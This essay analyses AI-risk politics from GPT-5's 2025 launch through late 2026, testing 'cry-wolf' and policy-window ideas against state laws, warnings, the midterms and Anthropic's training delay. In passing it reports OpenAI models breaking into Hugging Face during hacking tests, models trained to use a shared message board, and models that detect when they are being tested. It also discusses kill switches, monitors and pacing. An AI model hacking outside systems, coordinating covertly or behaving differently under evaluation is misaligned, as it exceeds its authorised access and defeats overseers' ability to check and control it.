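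Marcus concluded that Altman's promises had been false, which is hard to dispute. He also concluded that nobody should still expect to reach AGI just by making models bigger, but GPT-5 was poor evidence for that because it was not a much bigger model. *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, an edition of Transformer's weekly AI policy newsletter, argued that OpenAI had given a famous name to an incremental improvement. OpenAI had already released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 since GPT-4, so users had seen much of the improvement before GPT-5 arrived. The component that chose which version of GPT-5 answered each question was also broken at first, which made the model look worse than it was.

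Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, showed no stall in progress with GPT-5. METR measures software tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and estimates the length at which a model fails half the time. For GPT-5 this was about two hours and 17 minutes, which fitted the exponential trend of earlier models. The users' disappointment was partly justified, because METR also reported that working AI-written code often needed more effort before anyone could use it. That is a good reason to think the tests overstated what the models could do, but it does not show that improvement had slowed.

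### Two White House advisers

On 9 August David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. His full statement, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted with approval, was more careful than that opening. Sacks praised AI's progress and did not say that it had stalled. He argued that people who feared catastrophe had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a superintelligence. Instead, he said, the leading models had similar scores and companies kept overtaking one another. He called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself", though he allowed that the situation could change.

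Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further in the following weeks, writing that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that people in Washington were quickly concluding that GPT-5 had failed and AGI was no longer a worry. Transformer warned that Sacks and people like him might have "a false sense of security".

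This is the closest thing to a documented cry-wolf effect among people who make decisions about AI, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. It consists of posts by two officials and the impressions of writers who feared the effect. Transformer's remark that policymakers would "no doubt pick up on" the story of a slowdown was a prediction. Nobody surveyed officials or members of Congress before and after GPT-5's release.

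The two advisers also had little trust to lose. Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI in January, Vance had dismissed hand-wringing about safety in February, and in July the administration had agreed to let Nvidia resume selling some AI chips to China. Mowshowitz acknowledged, against his own fears, that Sacks had been saying much the same thing since joining the administration and that GPT-5 was only the latest talking point. Sacks seems to have used GPT-5 to support a view he already held, without losing trust in anyone.

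The argument was fairly weak. *AI 2027*, the forecast that Scott Alexander helped write, put the take-off in 2027, so nothing that happened in August 2025 could refute it. Suppose someone gave even odds that a rapid take-off would begin within ten years of January 2025, with every month equally likely. By the end of August, eight of the 120 months had passed without one, which should have moved the odds only from 50:50 to about 48:52. The close race between companies is better evidence, since it makes a single runaway winner less likely. But several companies could lose control of their models at about the same time.

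### State laws during the slump

Governors signed two of the most important American laws on catastrophic AI risk during the disillusionment that followed GPT-5's release. Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, 53 days after the release and exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. In December, Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties on developers.

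Legislative efforts that began before GPT-5 explain much of this. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and expanded it that summer after Newsom's group of experts had recommended transparency rules. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June, two months before GPT-5's release.

But a bill with momentum can still fail at the end, as SB 1047 did. California's legislature held its final votes in September, and both governors could have refused to sign. Transformer reported in August that the Consumer Technology Association had urged Newsom to oppose SB 53. It also reported that OpenAI had suggested that California treat the company as complying with state law because it had signed the European Union's code of practice. Both governors signed, though the story that AI progress had stalled would have given them a convenient reason to wait.

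Hochul weakened the RAISE Act before signing it. Negotiations cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and brought the text closer to California's law. She presented the result as a common standard for the two states. Industry pressure and the wish for uniform rules explain these changes at least as well as any loss of belief in AI's dangers.

Both laws also cost little to comply with, so support for them could survive a large drop in concern about AI risk. Under the cost–loss rule, a precaution that costs a thousandth of the loss it would prevent is worth taking whether the risk is 2% or 1%. A legislator who lowered their estimate from 2% to 1% after GPT-5 would have had no reason to drop it. A pause in training costs far more and could easily lose support after the same change. The two laws therefore show that disillusionment did not block modest rules,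 but not how it would have affected strict ones.

The federal government, by contrast, moved to block state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The White House later proposed a national framework that would override them. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy, listed the framework in July as not yet enacted. Trump had wanted to free AI companies from regulation since taking office, so both steps can be explained without the disappointment over GPT-5.

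### Belief returns

Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Sacks was still warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race. That month Dario Amodei published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In a passage quoted by Lockwood, Amodei wrote that every few months the public either becomes convinced that AI is "hitting a wall" or gets excited about a breakthrough, while the models' abilities rise smoothly. He thought AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help.

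Amodei has a commercial interest in that account, but events in 2026 supported it. In April, Claude Mythos Preview showed what AI could do to insecure software. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code four years earlier and now wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

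The most alarming event of the summer was an accident at OpenAI. While being tested on their hacking skills, the company's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI then discovered that for months it had been training models that could use what amounted to a shared message board. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became far more alarmed as they learned the details. Because the break-in had a victim, it was a stronger focusing event than any model launch.

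By early September companies had temporarily slowed some of their work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Pacing here means deliberately slowing the improvement of the most capable models. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter asking for more coordination on pacing.

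### The warnings of September

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He also wrote in his post that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

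Coxon told Axios that, as far as he had seen, Anthropic had not compromised safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also said that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them, which makes the tests harder to trust. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still had a financial interest in AI through his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but a warning that the whole industry may kill everyone seems unlikely to raise their value.

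Within a week Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for slower improvement of AI models and asked every leading company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, that democratic governments work with industry to govern the pace, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

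Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) collected the reactions in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed too, but said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid. Dan Selsam, who worked on making OpenAI's models more capable, thought pacing would not be enough, for much the same reason Coxon distrusted the tests. Barack Obama wrote that the potential impact of AI was "not overhyped" and that voluntary standards would not be enough.

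Trump reacted furiously, calling the risks a hoax and the opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy". He claimed that he was himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He called himself the "Hoax Buster" (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026).

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to the White House, where they signed a one-page "Accord on Super Intelligence" that he called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a formal version of self-regulation. The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and mentions future laws only vaguely. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility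 for safety. Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start".

The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. People who hear many stories of harm following dismissed warnings may become more willing to believe the next warning, as Europeans became more willing to believe warnings about genetically modified food after the scandal over infected beef.

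### Proposals in Congress

The most drastic of the many measures legislators proposed that autumn was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Reason magazine reported that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

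Other proposals had more support among Republicans. The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would set federal rules for the most advanced models and limit what states could do. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a "kill switch" for models that go rogue. They also report that Democrats feared Republicans would rush through a weaker bill between the election and January.

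The White House created a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence. According to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026), the group used its first meeting to commission a report on the risks AI poses to cybersecurity, biosecurity and human control of the models. Within weeks of Trump calling the risks a hoax, his administration was studying them. That could mean some officials had changed their minds, or only that the White House wanted to appear active before an election.

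### The midterms

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Observers disagree about how much AI contributed. The law firm WilmerHale described AI as a newly prominent issue, with candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) judged that AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

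The evidence from before the vote fits Hashim's judgement better. In a New York Times and Siena poll that let people give any answer, fewer than one voter in 200 named AI or data centres as the most important issue. But campaigns acted as though the subject could move some votes. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its messaging for almost half of the key races. Much of that messaging attacked Republicans for backing $80 billion in tax breaks for data-centre developers, but one advert in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction.

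Voters also passed more than 30 binding local and state measures to restrict data centres. These could slow AI, since Goldman Sachs warned that short-term bans might affect about 45% of planned growth in American capacity. But they are weak evidence that voters had accepted warnings about extinction, because a nearby data centre can raise electricity prices and use up land even if AI never escapes control.

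Advocates of AI safety also had far more money for elections in 2026 than they did after ChatGPT's release. In Kingdon's and Birkland's theories, organised advocates matter as much as public alarm. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It received no new donations in the quarter before the election and lost the only competitive race it entered on election night, while groups that favour safety rules did well.

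Hashim expected Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. The prediction has a date and a fairly clear outcome, so it will be easy to check. The obstacle is that Trump could veto the bill. If the Democrats end up with the 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats that Hashim thought possible the morning after the election, they would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. To override a veto with everyone voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim also edits a newsletter that had called Trump's position terrible policy, so the prediction may partly reflect what Hashim wants to happen.

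The Democrats may not agree among themselves either. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that many different kinds of Democrat won and that they have little consensus on what to do.

### November's deadlines and Anthropic's delay

The warnings became more urgent after the election. In early November, METR estimated that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote that fears of imminent catastrophe were higher than ever, and that some people in AI safety had given up on a political solution, which they thought was premature. California had just proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories, and Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act to cover the danger of AI that builds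 its own successors.

Later that month, in a lecture in Toronto, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. Coxon had spoken of the end of the decade. Unlike the famous statements of 2023, these warnings have deadlines. They are still imprecise, because Coxon said only that AI "could" kill everyone and Christiano gave no probability. If "high risk" means 50%, a listener who began by thinking Christiano's view and the view that there was no risk equally likely should, after three years without a takeover, give Christiano's view a one-in-three chance. Many listeners would probably lose more confidence in him than that. The warnings of autumn 2026 may therefore test the cry-wolf hypothesis better than GPT-5 did, but not until about 2029.

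On 30 November Amodei published a second essay. The part that drew most notice, reported by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, was that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. Amodei gives the length of the delay as at least six weeks, from November to January, in a paragraph that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay was meant to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

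The delay partly answered a challenge from both sides. In September Sacks had told the companies that they could slow down without anyone's permission and that doing so would earn them goodwill. In October Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, complained that Amodei was talking about leading by example while waiting for others to move first. Anthropic has now moved first, though only slightly. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. It proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing.

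In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. They believe that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so they think companies should pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international agreement.

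The prevention paradox will make the delay hard to judge afterwards, especially since Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic could make that easier by publishing the faults it found and fixed in those weeks.

### Attention, proposals and laws

| | August to December 2025 | January to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Talk of a stall, and two White House advisers dismiss fears of take-off or imminent AGI | Coxon's resignation, calls for a slowdown from company heads, AI in campaign adverts |
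| Federal proposals | A push to override state AI laws | FRONTIER Act, Sanders–Casar ban |
| State action on catastrophic risk | SB 53 and the RAISE Act signed | New California proposals |
| Voluntary steps | Companies' existing safety policies | White House accord, Anthropic's training delay |
| New federal law on catastrophic risk | None | None |

The table seems to contradict the policy-window hypothesis, because governors signed two binding laws in the slump and Congress passed none in the boom, but laws take time to pass. SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature, even though California had debated a similar bill the year before. By early December, less than three months had passed since the alarm of September 2026. If Congress passes a strong law in 2027, supporters of the hypothesis can fairly count it as a delayed result of the boom. Their case will be weaker if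 another year passes with only hearings and accords.

### Did the doubts of 2025 last?

If the events of 2025 had damaged the credibility of the people warning about AI risk, we would expect their opponents to have cited the failed predictions in 2026. In the replies that Hashim and colleagues quote, Sacks and Vance did not. Sacks had argued in August 2025 that the evidence was against a take-off. In September 2026 he conceded that the unreleased models might be frightening and instead questioned the companies' motives, suspecting "just another bid for regulatory capture" or a trick to influence the election. Morris's model describes the same suspicion, which can arise without a false alarm.

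Vance's remarks show a similar change. In Paris in February 2025, he told governments to stop worrying so much about safety. In September 2026, he said that people who believed they were building Frankenstein should stop, and should not ask the government for regulation. He had become more willing to discuss the danger, at least as something the companies believed in, but no more willing to legislate. Officials' answers to a survey question about whether they trusted the warnings would not, on their own, show that difference.

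The disappointment over GPT-5 may still have had a lasting effect. Some officials who heard in 2025 that AGI was a fantasy may have responded more slowly in 2026 than they otherwise would have, though nobody has interviewed them to find out. The slump may also have used up time that a more worried government could have spent preparing. But this administration had opposed most AI regulation before GPT-5, so it would probably have done little even if the model had been more impressive. A stronger sign of lost credibility would be a legislator who supported strict rules in 2023, turned against them after GPT-5 and stayed sceptical through the autumn of 2026, but no prominent example has emerged in the public debate.

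Several other causes can explain why the warnings got a better hearing in 2026. The models were visibly more capable, and OpenAI's had broken into another company. People worried about their jobs and electricity bills, which gave politicians reasons to criticise AI companies without mentioning extinction. An unpopular president had also taken the companies' side, so Democrats could attack both at once. Republicans in close races noticed, and Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, said in September that "we must slow down development of AI". Senator Susan Collins of Maine spoke of balancing its promise against its risks. Both were less than two months from an election, so their statements are better evidence of what they thought voters wanted than of renewed trust in the people giving the warnings.
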